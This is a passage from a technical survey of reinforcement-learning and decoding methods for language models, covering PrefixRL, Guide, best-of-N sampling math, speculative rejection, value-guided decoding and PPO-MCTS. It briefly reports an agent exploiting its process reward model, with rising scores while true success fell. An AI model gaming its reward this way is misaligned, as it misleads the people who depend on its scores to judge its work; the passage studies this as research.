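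Some of this gain could be memorisation, since the policy trained on these problems and a prefix containing 80% of a long solution may already state the answer. The held-out tests are better evidence. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, PrefixRL improved pass@1 by 12% over the same baseline at matched compute. If that means percentage points, it amounts to three or four more problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* also mentions a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME but doesn't name the baseline, so the 12% figure is easier to interpret.

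Part of the saving comes from shorter rollouts. Three-quarters of the training problems start partway through an answer, so each batch generates less than half as many tokens as in plain training. The baseline was fine-tuned on a small set of correct answers, which made its choices much more predictable, and its pass@64 fell after about 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. PrefixRL uses those answers only as context, and its pass@32 on the training problems kept rising.

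### Back-generalisation to the original problems

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on problems with prefixes in a certain range of lengths, leaving out the original problems. Accuracy rose first on prefixes of about those lengths, then on shorter ones, and finally on the problems with no prefix. They call this back-generalisation. It took longer when all the prefixes were very long, though there was a measurable gain after 800 steps. DR-PO relied on a mild form of the same effect, because it never trained directly on the first token of a summary.

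One possible explanation is that the policy gets better at completing certain prefixes and occasionally writes one of them by itself. That alone doesn't explain why the policy also began its answers differently, at positions where it had never trained. The openings could change because the policy uses the same weights for every prefix. In a table with a separate entry for each prefix, training on later entries could not change the earlier ones.

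The policy's answers can shift away from the strategy in the prefix during training. In a test on a single problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about graphs, and at first about 90% of the policy's continuations did too. That share fell steadily as training continued, while mentions of Dirichlet's theorem rose from below 2%. The same shift appeared when the policy answered the original problem without a prefix. The researchers conclude that a policy trained with PrefixRL can unlearn a poor strategy even when the prefix suggests it. Their evidence is limited to two problems and a keyword count, which doesn't show whether an answer used the theorem it mentioned.

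To find out when learning transfers, they also put another problem and its full solution in the prompt before the problem to be answered. One problem was about the number of games each team in a league could play, and another was about the number of friends each person in a group could have. Both involve how many connections each point in a network has. With the friendship problem and its solution in the prompt, training on the league problem raised pass@4 to 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem. Training on the league problem alone raised pass@4 on that problem to only 18%.

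An unrelated geometry problem in the prompt gave no such benefit, which suggests that the context has to share something with the task. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because the friendship problem's answer is a single number that was visible in the prompt. The policy may have learned that number even though it did not learn to reproduce the full solution.

### Prefixes that transfer poorly

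Back-generalisation was less reliable when the prefixes came from another model family. In the full PrefixRL procedure, prefixes from Qwen3-4B helped Llama about as much as its own did. But when the researchers trained Llama only on prefixed problems, mostly with long Qwen prefixes, it improved little on shorter prefixes or the original problems, even after 800 iterations. They suggest that long prefixes from another model put the policy in states it would almost never reach by itself, so training there does little to change how it starts an answer. Training on a wider range of prefix lengths worked better.

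Prefixes from Llama were noticeably less useful for training Qwen. Collecting them also took more attempts, because Llama is the weaker model and found correct answers less often. *Reuse your FLOPs* describes this transfer from Llama to Qwen as effective in its main text but reports the weaker results in its appendix. Taking prefixes from another model therefore seems most useful when that model is better at the task.

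### Giving help only when it is needed

PrefixRL fixes its cuts before training, although the policy may need less help as it improves. AdaBack (Amani et al., 2025) instead adjusts the amount of help by searching for the smallest part of a human-written solution that improves performance. *Reuse your FLOPs* describes AdaBack as hard to scale to large datasets and long reasoning, but does not compare against it in its main experiments.

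Guide, a method from Nath and colleagues, adds a hint to the prompt only after every ordinary rollout for a question has failed, then samples a second group of answers. GPT-4o writes the hints from human solutions, with instructions to suggest a direction without revealing the solution path. The policy still writes the whole answer, so this isn't strictly a reset.

Guide also adjusts the update, because the trained model will have to answer without hints. For hinted answers, the ratio that GRPO clips becomes the token's new probability without the hint divided by its old probability with the hint. If a token had a probability of 0.6 with the hint and 0.03 without it, the ratio starts at 0.05, and the token has little influence on the update. The correction therefore gives the least weight to the tokens that depended most on the hint. Nath and colleagues also reshape these ratios, which may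 reduce this effect. PrefixRL doesn't make this correction and relies on back-generalisation instead.

Nath and colleagues prove that a small Guide update improves the policy more than a GRPO update if the hinted answers have a positive advantage on average. The extra improvement on each question is proportional to p(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate without a hint and k is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts and a fixed advantage for the hinted answers, the extra improvement is largest when p is about 11%, and about 44 times smaller when p is 0.1%. It is zero when p is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any extra improvement on problems that the policy cannot solve without a hint.

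In experiments with 7B and 32B models, Guide improved the average score across mathematics benchmarks by up to 4% over GRPO. On 500 MATH problems, the 7B model solved 82.7% with one attempt each, compared with 80.8% for a version of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Guide samples a second group whenever the first fails, so it uses more computation than GRPO with groups of the same size.

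### Resets for a language-model agent

An agent that acts over many turns can also go a long time without success. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tested resets in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its reward came from a process reward model, which estimates how promising each action is given the history of the game. In the reset version, half of the training histories came from the agent's own games and half from an expert policy's. The agent's success rate peaked at 82%, versus 73.9% without the expert histories.

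In this method, the agent reads a history and writes its next action. The process reward model scores the action without the game having to continue, so the method doesn't have to restore the game's state.

Choudhury also got this improvement in a run without expert histories, by adding an instruction to the prompt to explore possible strategies and removing it for the update. That agent peaked at 84%. The evaluation used about 134 games, so the 8-point gain from resets is less than twice its sampling error.

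### Which steps carry over to a learned reward model

PrefixRL, R³ and Guide all use verifiable rewards. Choudhury's agent trained against a learned model, but that model had learned from the actual outcomes of games. RLHF usually has neither verifiable rewards nor actual outcomes to check against.

Training stalls differently with a reward model, which gives slightly different scores even to eight bad summaries, so the advantages are rarely all zero. GRPO also divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If half of a group scores −2.01 and the other half −1.99, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if half had failed and half had succeeded. The policy continues to learn, but possibly from noise. A better opening could still help by leading to answers with more meaningful differences.

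Collecting the prefixes is harder because rejection sampling needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Keeping the highest-scoring of thousands of samples would favour answers that the reward model overrates. DR-PO avoids this by taking its prefixes from human answers, but such answers may not exist for the hardest tasks.

The consistency proof relies on a maximum reward of 1, which a reward model's score doesn't have. A similar result follows from the closed-form optimum for KL-regularised training, π⋆. After any prefix, π⋆ gives each completion a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), which is also the optimal distribution for training from that prefix with the same penalty. A single policy is therefore optimal for both the prefixed and the original prompts, provided that the network can represent it. However, it is optimal for the reward model's score, which may differ from the true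 reward.

Back-generalisation should still occur, since it comes from shared weights and not from the type of reward, but it could spread mistakes as well as improvements. If the reward model overrates a certain way of completing good openings, the policy may start to write that way from the prompt too. Even without expert histories, one of Choudhury's agents learned to exploit its process reward model. From step 400 of training onward, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the reward model's scores kept rising.

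## Best-of-N sampling against a reward model

Best-of-N sampling generates N complete answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training. N is the only setting, and developers can change it for each question. A larger N takes more computation, but the user may not wait much longer, since a graphics processor (GPU) can generate many answers at once.

### The win rate and the KL divergence

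If answers are compared by reward model score and no two scores are equal, best-of-8 beats a single sample from the same policy 8/9 of the time. The comparison uses nine answers, eight for best-of-8 and one for the single sample. Each is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-8 loses only when the single sample scores highest. For N samples, the win rate is N/(N + 1). People may judge the same answers differently from the reward model.

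The KL divergence also follows from how answers rank. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N samples ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so its probability density at u is N·uᴺ⁻¹. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, or log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of N samples, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives

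KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so the divergence cannot exceed log N. The returned answer usually ranks slightly below the top, which puts the divergence almost one nat below this bound when N is large.

The table gives both quantities, along with the chance that a rare kind of answer appears at least once among the samples.

| N | Win rate | KL, nats | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 answer | Chance of seeing a 1-in-a-million answer |
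|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 2% | 0.0002% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 8% | 0.0008% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 47% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, which doubles its probability, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The win rate is 75%, also lower than N/(N + 1), because a single sample from the original model is the same output half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

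The formula is accurate when the policy rarely produces the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If that probability is one in a million, the error at N = 64 is at most 0.008 nats. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", they found that the formula gives a value well above the true divergence when N is only about 20. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves from the original policy.

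### What a larger N buys

The reward model can only select an answer that the policy has written. If a kind of answer has probability p, it appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. It takes 69 samples to have an even chance of seeing a 1-in-100 answer, and about 693,000 for a 1-in-a-million answer. Best-of-64 can make a policy reliably give good answers that it already gives occasionally, but it can do almost nothing for the problems that PrefixRL trains on, where even 512 attempts rarely produce a success.

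Additional samples bring diminishing gains in score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 8 samples is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 is 2.3 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Under some strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-N by the closed-form optimum of KL-regularised training, with a KL penalty weight β that shrinks slowly as N grows.

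Unlike training with a fixed β, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the answers to one prompt score between 1.0 and 1.1, and those to another between 1 and 5. Best-of-8 moves equally far from the original policy on both prompts. A policy trained with a fixed β would move much further on the second, which helps if the larger differences are real and hurts if the reward model has overestimated them.

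### How close best-of-N comes to the best trade-off

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate against the original policy at a given KL divergence. A policy's win rate is the average rank u of its answers, so this is KL-regularised training with the score replaced by the rank. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(cu), where c determines how far the policy moves from the original, and rescales the results to sum to one.

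Best-of-N comes very close to this optimum. With two samples, it wins 66.7% of the time at a divergence of 0.193 nats, while the optimal policy with the same divergence wins 67.6%, the largest gap for any N. With eight samples, the figures are 88.9% and 89.0%. Beirami and colleagues found a similar match in a model with just three outputs, where the calculation for continuous scores doesn't apply. The two policies' probabilities for the three outputs clearly differed, but their win rates at each level of divergence were almost the same.

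Gui and colleagues' result means that no training method can beat best-of-N by more than a percentage point at the same divergence, as long as the reward model judges both and ties are rare. The result does not consider how much computation each method needs. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-N with a rule that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a threshold score. If 30% of answers reach the threshold, the rule has the same divergence as best-of-8 and needs only 3.3 samples on average, but it wins only 85% of the time. If one answer in eight reaches the threshold, the rule needs eight samples on average and wins 93.8% of the time, but its divergence rises to 2.08 nats. Provided that someone can set a suitable threshold for each prompt, the rule wins more often than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, though less often at the same divergence.

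The result also doesn't cover the true reward, which can fall at large N because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a more pessimistic selection rule to address this.

### What a divergence of 16.3 nats means

In the summarisation experiment by Chang and colleagues, PPO's final policy had a KL divergence of 16.32 nats from the SFT policy. For large N, the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is close to log N − 1, which equals 16.32 when N is about 33 million. This does not mean that PPO's summaries were as good as the best of 33 million samples.

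A policy can move far from the SFT policy without its answers improving. If the SFT policy spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 equally good wordings of a summary, a policy that always writes the same one has moved log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Small changes also add up over a long answer. In a 50-token summary, making each token about 1.4 times as likely as before moves the policy 16.3 nats.

By the formula, best-of-N sampling would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples to reach DPO's divergence of 37.33 nats in the same experiment, yet DPO's win rate was almost ten points below PPO's. Gui and colleagues also found that a model's response length could vary a lot with little effect on its estimated divergence.

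The gain in score gives a better estimate of how many samples best-of-N would need to match PPO. PPO raised the average reward-model score by 1.68 points. If the SFT policy's summaries of a given post have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-13 would achieve about the same gain. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gain would take well over 1,000 samples. Chang and colleagues report only overall averages, so the right number is uncertain, but both estimates are far below 33 million.

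### WebGPT's comparison with PPO

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports an early direct comparison of PPO and best-of-N. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based web browser, mostly to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and used it for both methods.

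With the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred best-of-64 to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68% of the time, and preferred PPO's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. The reward model would have scored best-of-64 higher than the baseline about 98.5% of the time, so most of best-of-64's apparent advantage did not carry over to human judgement. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because people disagree about which answer is better.

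Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than PPO. It used far more computation per question, and its 64 attempts could visit many more websites before the reward model compared the results. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from the fine-tuned model and best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on PPO's answers. PPO also depends on well-chosen training settings, which best-of-N doesn't need. Finally, tuning the fine-tuned model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of PPO's original lead over it.

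Using PPO and best-of-N together gave little benefit over best-of-N alone. Both methods optimised for the same reward model's scores, and PPO made the policy's answers less varied, which left fewer distinct answers to choose from. By contrast, best-of-8 added over three points to PPO's win rate for the summarisation models in RLGF, but Chang and colleagues used another language model as the judge.

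The best N increased with model size. For a fixed amount of computation per question, sensible combinations were 4 samples from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from the largest model. Beyond a certain number of samples, it was better to spend the same computation on a larger model. Nakano and colleagues based these findings on scores from a separate reward model, which had tracked human preferences well for best-of-N.

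### Later comparisons with trained models

*RewardBench 2* (2025) argues that best-of-N is better understood as a way to use more computation on each answer than as an alternative to RLHF, since it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers still have to choose how much computation to use for training and how much for sampling, and recent studies differ on how many samples per answer are needed to match the gains from training.

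*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs that draw pictures, and measured the best score among N samples at successive training checkpoints. Later checkpoints scored higher than an early one, checkpoint 30, but their lead shrank as N grew. Fitted lines suggest that checkpoint 30 would catch up at between one million and 100 million samples. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues had reported in 2025 that 100 to 1,000 samples were enough to cancel out the gains from training.

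The larger estimate is less certain because it depends on the lead continuing to shrink along a straight line. The early version had already received some training, so an untrained model might need even more samples. The two tasks may also differ, since a weak mathematics model can occasionally get the right number by luck, while a good picture needs many parts to be right. In the graphics study, the best of N was chosen by the task's own score. Choosing with a reward model that sometimes picked the wrong picture would take more samples to do as well.

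Studies of image generators show a similar disagreement. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compared trained versions of the image model SD3.5-M with best-of-N from the original model, using prompts that were not in the training data. The advantage of training shrank or reversed at large N. Another study of the same model concluded that one image from the trained version matched or beat best-of-N, even though the best-of-N images were selected with the same reward used for evaluation. These results come from automatic rewards for images, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries or advice.

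Sampling can sometimes match or outperform reinforcement learning, even without a reward model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work that does this by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, in which likely answers become even more likely. These results suggest that the base model already had some of the abilities that training appears to add.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how far best-of-N can outperform a trained policy. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and training data from the reference policy, and compares the best of K samples from the reference policy with one answer from the trained policy. If K is smaller than m, the number of answers in each training group, the difference in reward is at most β log m plus a multiple of the training loss. With β at 0.01 and groups of 16, the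 first term is under 0.03. But the multiple can be large, so the bound is useful only if training has made the loss very small.

### Training a policy that will be sampled several times

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score of a policy's answers, but a user of best-of-N sees only the best one. A policy that always scores 0.6 has a higher average than one that scores 0.9 a quarter of the time and 0.4 otherwise. But the best of eight samples from the second policy scores 0.9 about 90% of the time.

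*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes ways of changing GRPO's advantages to suit best-of-N sampling. In one, only the highest-scoring answer in a group gets a nonzero advantage, equal to its score minus the group average. For scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the best answer's advantage is about 0.37. Another version subtracts the second-best score instead, which gives the best answer 0.4. Neither version rewards the policy for making its mediocre answers more consistent.

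*InfAlign* (2024) transforms the rewards before training to suit how developers will use the policy. With best-of-4, the resulting policy did better than one trained with a limited form of GRPO. Both methods scored 100 answers per prompt, but this form of GRPO drew all its answers from a fixed policy and trained for only two passes over the data. Full GRPO keeps sampling from the policy as it improves, so it might have done better.

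### A laboratory's use of scored samples

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions. Claude answered each question many times in parallel, and a learned scoring model chose one of the answers without access to the correct one. With computation equivalent to 256 independent samples, Claude scored 84.8% overall and 96.5% on the physics questions. Each sample could use up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, although Claude usually stopped well short of that limit.

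Anthropic also tried majority voting, which returns the most common answer, and found that accuracy with the scoring model kept improving after voting levelled off. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes voting more likely to return the wrong answer, while a good scoring model can still pick the correct one. Voting is also hard to apply to summaries or advice, where two answers rarely match exactly.

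Anthropic did not include parallel sampling in the model it released, and the post does not explain how the scoring model was trained. The result shows how much selection can improve performance on questions with a definite answer, but few ordinary uses would justify the extra computation.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Much of best-of-N's computation goes into finishing answers that were never likely to win. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reduce this waste by scoring answers while the model is still writing them. The method works as follows:

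1. Start far more answers than the GPU's memory could hold at full length.
2. Let them all grow until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score the partial answers with the reward model and drop a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring.
4. Continue the rest, repeating steps 2 and 3 whenever the memory fills up again.
5. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

Suppose the memory holds 240,000 tokens, enough for 120 answers of 2,000 tokens each. The program can start with 2,400 answers and let them reach 100 tokens each. Dropping half leaves 1,200, which can grow to 200 tokens each before the memory is full again. After three more rounds and a final cut at 1,600 tokens, 75 answers remain, and the model finishes them. It writes about 750,000 tokens in total, compared with 4.8 million for finishing all 2,400 answers.

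To estimate the possible saving, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every answer with a lower early score than the eventual winner would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. In practice, the winner's early score isn't known while the answers are being generated, so the method stops a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. A smaller share leaves more candidates and tends to produce a higher final score, but takes slightly longer.

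In tests with Llama-3-8B on a set of general instructions, speculative rejection on one GPU matched the scores of best-of-N on 16 to 32 GPUs in a similar amount of time. Part of this advantage may come from the software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient program for speculative rejection but used a standard library routine for best-of-N.

They also used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers with those from best-of-120. The table gives the win rates when half the candidates were dropped in each round.

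| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Speculative rejection did worse than best-of-3840 with Mistral-7B but beat it by 14 points with Llama-3-8B. The method is meant to approximate best-of-N with less computation, so the savings can't explain that lead. Early rejection may favour answers that are good throughout, and GPT-4-Turbo might rate these higher than answers that score well only once complete.

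The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct because its answers are shorter, which leaves fewer chances to reject any, and because it had already been trained to follow instructions. More sampling helped this model little anyway. By the same argument as for N/(N + 1), the reward model would score the best of 3,840 independent samples higher than the best of 120 about 97% of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo preferred the best of 3,840 only 53.4% of the time.

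An early score is informative when an answer's opening determines how the rest will go. In Sun and colleagues' example, a model is asked how to hack into a bank account. An opening that warned never to do so scored 2.92, and its finished answer scored 8.19. An opening that described how hackers usually start scored −1.88, and its finished answer scored −0.50. Early scores are less useful for a mathematical solution that starts confidently but has a mistake near the end, or for an explanation that begins with slow but necessary groundwork. How well early scores predict final ones also varies between prompts, so rejecting a fixed share of answers can be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

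Reward models are especially prone to such errors because they normally learn from complete answers, and may give a good opening a low score because it is unfinished. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the expected final score from a partial answer, which would make them value functions.

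## Value-guided decoding and tree search

Besides identifying weak candidates for early rejection, a value function can guide the policy during generation by favouring tokens or passages that are likely to lead to a high reward. The policy's weights stay fixed, so developers only need to train the value function, but every answer takes extra computation.

### The optimal next-token rule

The closed-form optimum of KL-regularised training, π⋆, gives each complete answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). To find the probability of a next token a after prefix s, add up these weights over every answer that begins with s followed by a. Then divide by the total for every answer that begins with s. The result is

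π⋆(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · W(s, a) / W(s)

where W(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the SFT policy's completions of s, and W(s, a) is the same average for completions that start with a.

Suppose the SFT policy gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B a probability of 0.3. Each completion earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and 10% succeed after A, compared with 60% after B. With β at 0.5, a success has a weight of exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and a failure has a weight of 1. The average weight W is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.64 after A and 0.4 + 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.83 after B. Multiplying by the SFT probabilities gives 1.15 for A and 1.45 for B, and normalizing these raises B's probability from 0.3 to about 0.56.

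If W is known, using this rule for every token draws an exact sample from π⋆ by generating a single answer, because each W in the product cancels with the next, leaving only exp(r/β) for the finished answer and Z(x) for the prompt. The hard part is estimating W. If rewards are 0 or 1, the chance of success p is enough, since W = 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1). A reward model's scores are more difficult because a few rare completions can determine the average. With β at 0.1, a completion that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much.

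*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule that multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/β), where V is the average reward of the completions. In the example, this gives B a probability of 0.54, close to the exact answer. But with β at 0.1, the simpler rule gives 0.98 and the exact rule gives 0.72. The simpler rule is optimal for choosing a single token when the unguided model will write the rest. If guidance continues to the end, it can steer many answers that start with A toward a high reward, so there is less reason to avoid A.

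### Learning to score a partial answer

The most direct way to learn V is to sample complete answers from the base model, score them, and train a network to predict the final score from each prefix. FUDGE (2021) works this way. The individual targets are noisy, as in REFUEL, but least squares fits their average.

Controlled Decoding also introduces its own version of the network, CD-Q. Its training target is the actual reward if the answer is finished, and otherwise the average of the network's own predictions one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q can therefore learn from answers that other models wrote. When Mudgal and colleagues used both networks to predict the length of finished responses, FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

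As with early rejection, a reward model trained on finished answers may underrate a good opening because the summary is incomplete. It may also overrate an opening that concludes too early to be continued well. The value function should give a higher score to the opening that leads to better summaries on average.

Models that learn to judge prefixes can be less accurate on complete answers. Mudgal and colleagues tested how often models could identify which of two finished responses people had preferred. The reward model was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for FUDGE. If the reward model is available at inference time, it may therefore be better to guide decoding with the value function and use the reward model to select the final response.

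### Choosing tokens or whole blocks

Controlled Decoding can apply its scorer to every token, using the rule above, or to blocks of text. In the block version, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats from there. This generates about as much text as best-of-K, but the user can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for all K answers to finish.

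Repeatedly selecting among K options has a strong effect even when K is small. By the best-of-N formula, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most 0.96 nats when choosing among six options and 2.93 when choosing among 50. Three rounds of choosing among six can therefore move the policy about as far as best-of-50. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, block-level CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-50 on both length and KL divergence.

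Length is an unusually easy reward because there is no doubt about what it measures. In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger language model as the judge, token-level guidance offered little improvement over trained baselines such as PPO and DPO. Block-level guidance did much better but still fell short of best-of-K at the same divergence, as it did on Reddit summaries. Shorter blocks generally gave worse results, perhaps because they give the scorer less evidence and require more decisions. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens because these would be no more efficient than best-of-K.

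With the same amount of sampling, block-level CD-Q beat best-of-K applied to a DPO-trained model on length at K = 4, 8 and 16. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods performed about equally when both were applied to a DPO-trained model with K = 4, but CD-Q produced the first words sooner.

The block method's scorer, trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model, also matched best-of-K on a larger one without retraining. Developers can change the balance between rewards for each request, which would take another training run with PPO or DPO. Guiding for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer, so Mudgal and colleagues subtracted a length score during decoding. This kept the length steady but reduced the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness.

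### Training the value function on guided answers

Guidance changes the text that the value function has to judge. A value function trained on the base model's answers has little experience of the prefixes that strong guidance produces, and may be least accurate where the program relies on it most. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address this mismatch with iterative value refinement (IVR):

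1. Sample four answers to each prompt from the base policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Train the value function to predict the final score from every prefix.
3. Use the value function to guide the policy as it writes a new set of answers.
4. Score these answers and train the value function on them.

The experiments used two rounds of value training. The value function was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and it guided policies with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Block-level search kept several candidate answers, generated several continuations of each, and retained the continuations with the highest values. The table gives the average reward of the final answers. ARGS scores partial answers with the reward model itself, and VAS trains its value function only on the base policy's answers.

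| Guidance | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| IVR, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

As expected, using a reward model on partial answers gave the smallest gains. The second round of IVR helped dialogue much more than summaries, and a third round raised the dialogue reward only to 3.15. Token-level guidance on summaries gives better evidence for the mismatch. Once divergence from the base policy passed 0.4 nats per token, the other methods' rewards fell, while IVR's reached about 3.5 at 0.8 nats.

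These scores come from the same reward model that provided the training targets, so Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 300 dialogues. IVR beat the base policy 77.5% of the time, DPO 72.5% and FUDGE 64.9%. Each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 2.5 points in a single run, so IVR's lead over DPO is less certain than its lead over FUDGE.

Liu and colleagues estimate that IVR needs half as much training computation per batch as DPO. However, IVR calls the value function throughout every answer, while a DPO-trained model needs no extra computation to answer. Compared with guiding every fourth token, guiding every token took 2.7 times as long on summaries and 4.4 times as long on dialogue. Guiding every second token took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and gave the highest rewards. The comparisons show that IVR improves the value function, but they did not include best-of-N, so they do not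 show that guidance is the best use of the computation.

A safety experiment suggests that a value function benefits from training on bad answers as well as good ones. Liu and colleagues tested an uncensored version of Llama-3 on 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Without guidance, 65.3% of its responses were safe. Guidance from a value function trained on a safer model's answers raised this to 81.0%, while one trained on the uncensored model's own answers raised it to 86.2%. The uncensored model's answers were probably more varied and included more of the openings that guidance had to avoid.

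### How PPO-MCTS searches

PPO trains a value network alongside the policy, but developers usually discard it afterwards. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2023) introduced PPO-MCTS, which keeps this network and uses it for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS, which the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead, builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the ones that look most promising.

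To choose each token, PPO-MCTS runs a number of simulations, S. Each simulation has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Start at the current prefix and move down the tree, taking at each point the token with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)). Stop on reaching a prefix that no simulation has explored. Here p is the policy's probability for the token, N(s) is the number of visits to the current prefix, N(s′) is the number of visits to the prefix that the token leads to, and c controls how much the search explores.
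2. **Expansion.** Run the policy on the new prefix and add its k most likely next tokens to the tree as new branches.
3. **Evaluation.** Use the value network to predict the reward from the new prefix. If the answer is finished, use its actual reward where available.
4. **Backup.** Go back up the path, adding one to each visit count and updating the values. The Q of a token becomes its immediate reward plus the value of the prefix it leads to. The value of a prefix becomes the average Q of its branches, weighted by visits.

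Suppose c is 8 and the search has visited the current prefix 16 times. The token "good" has a probability of 0.6, 11 visits and a Q of 2.0, while "kind" has a probability of 0.3, 2 visits and a Q of 1.5. The exploration term adds 1.6 for "good" and 3.2 for "kind", for totals of 3.6 and 4.7. The next simulation therefore tries "kind", despite its lower Q. If "kind" turns out to lead to poor continuations, its Q falls and the search returns to "good".

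After the S simulations, the program chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each option. It then repeats the search from the longer prefix, reusing the part of the tree below the chosen token.

PPO-MCTS adapts standard MCTS to a PPO-trained language model. It evaluates positions with the value network, as later versions of AlphaGo did, instead of playing the game to the end as basic MCTS does. It also includes PPO's per-token KL penalty in Q, so a branch with a high predicted reward can still score lower than others if the trained policy differs greatly from the initial policy on that branch's tokens. When a simulation reaches the end of an answer, PPO-MCTS skips expansion and goes straight to backup.

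The most important change in PPO-MCTS is that it starts every untried branch at the value of the prefix above it, whereas standard MCTS starts it at zero. PPO's values can be in the tens, so if the first branch has a value of 12 and the others start at zero, the search may never try the others. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the success rate was 86.7% with this change and at best 79.7% without it.

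### PPO-MCTS against PPO and best-of-N

Liu and colleagues tested PPO-MCTS on four tasks. In sentiment steering, the model had to continue a negative text positively or a positive text negatively. In toxicity reduction, it had to continue prompts without using offensive language. The third task was to write a statement of commonsense knowledge that would help another model answer a question. The fourth used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chatbot trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

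| Task and measure | PPO | Best-of-N | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, success rate | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Negative sentiment, success rate | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
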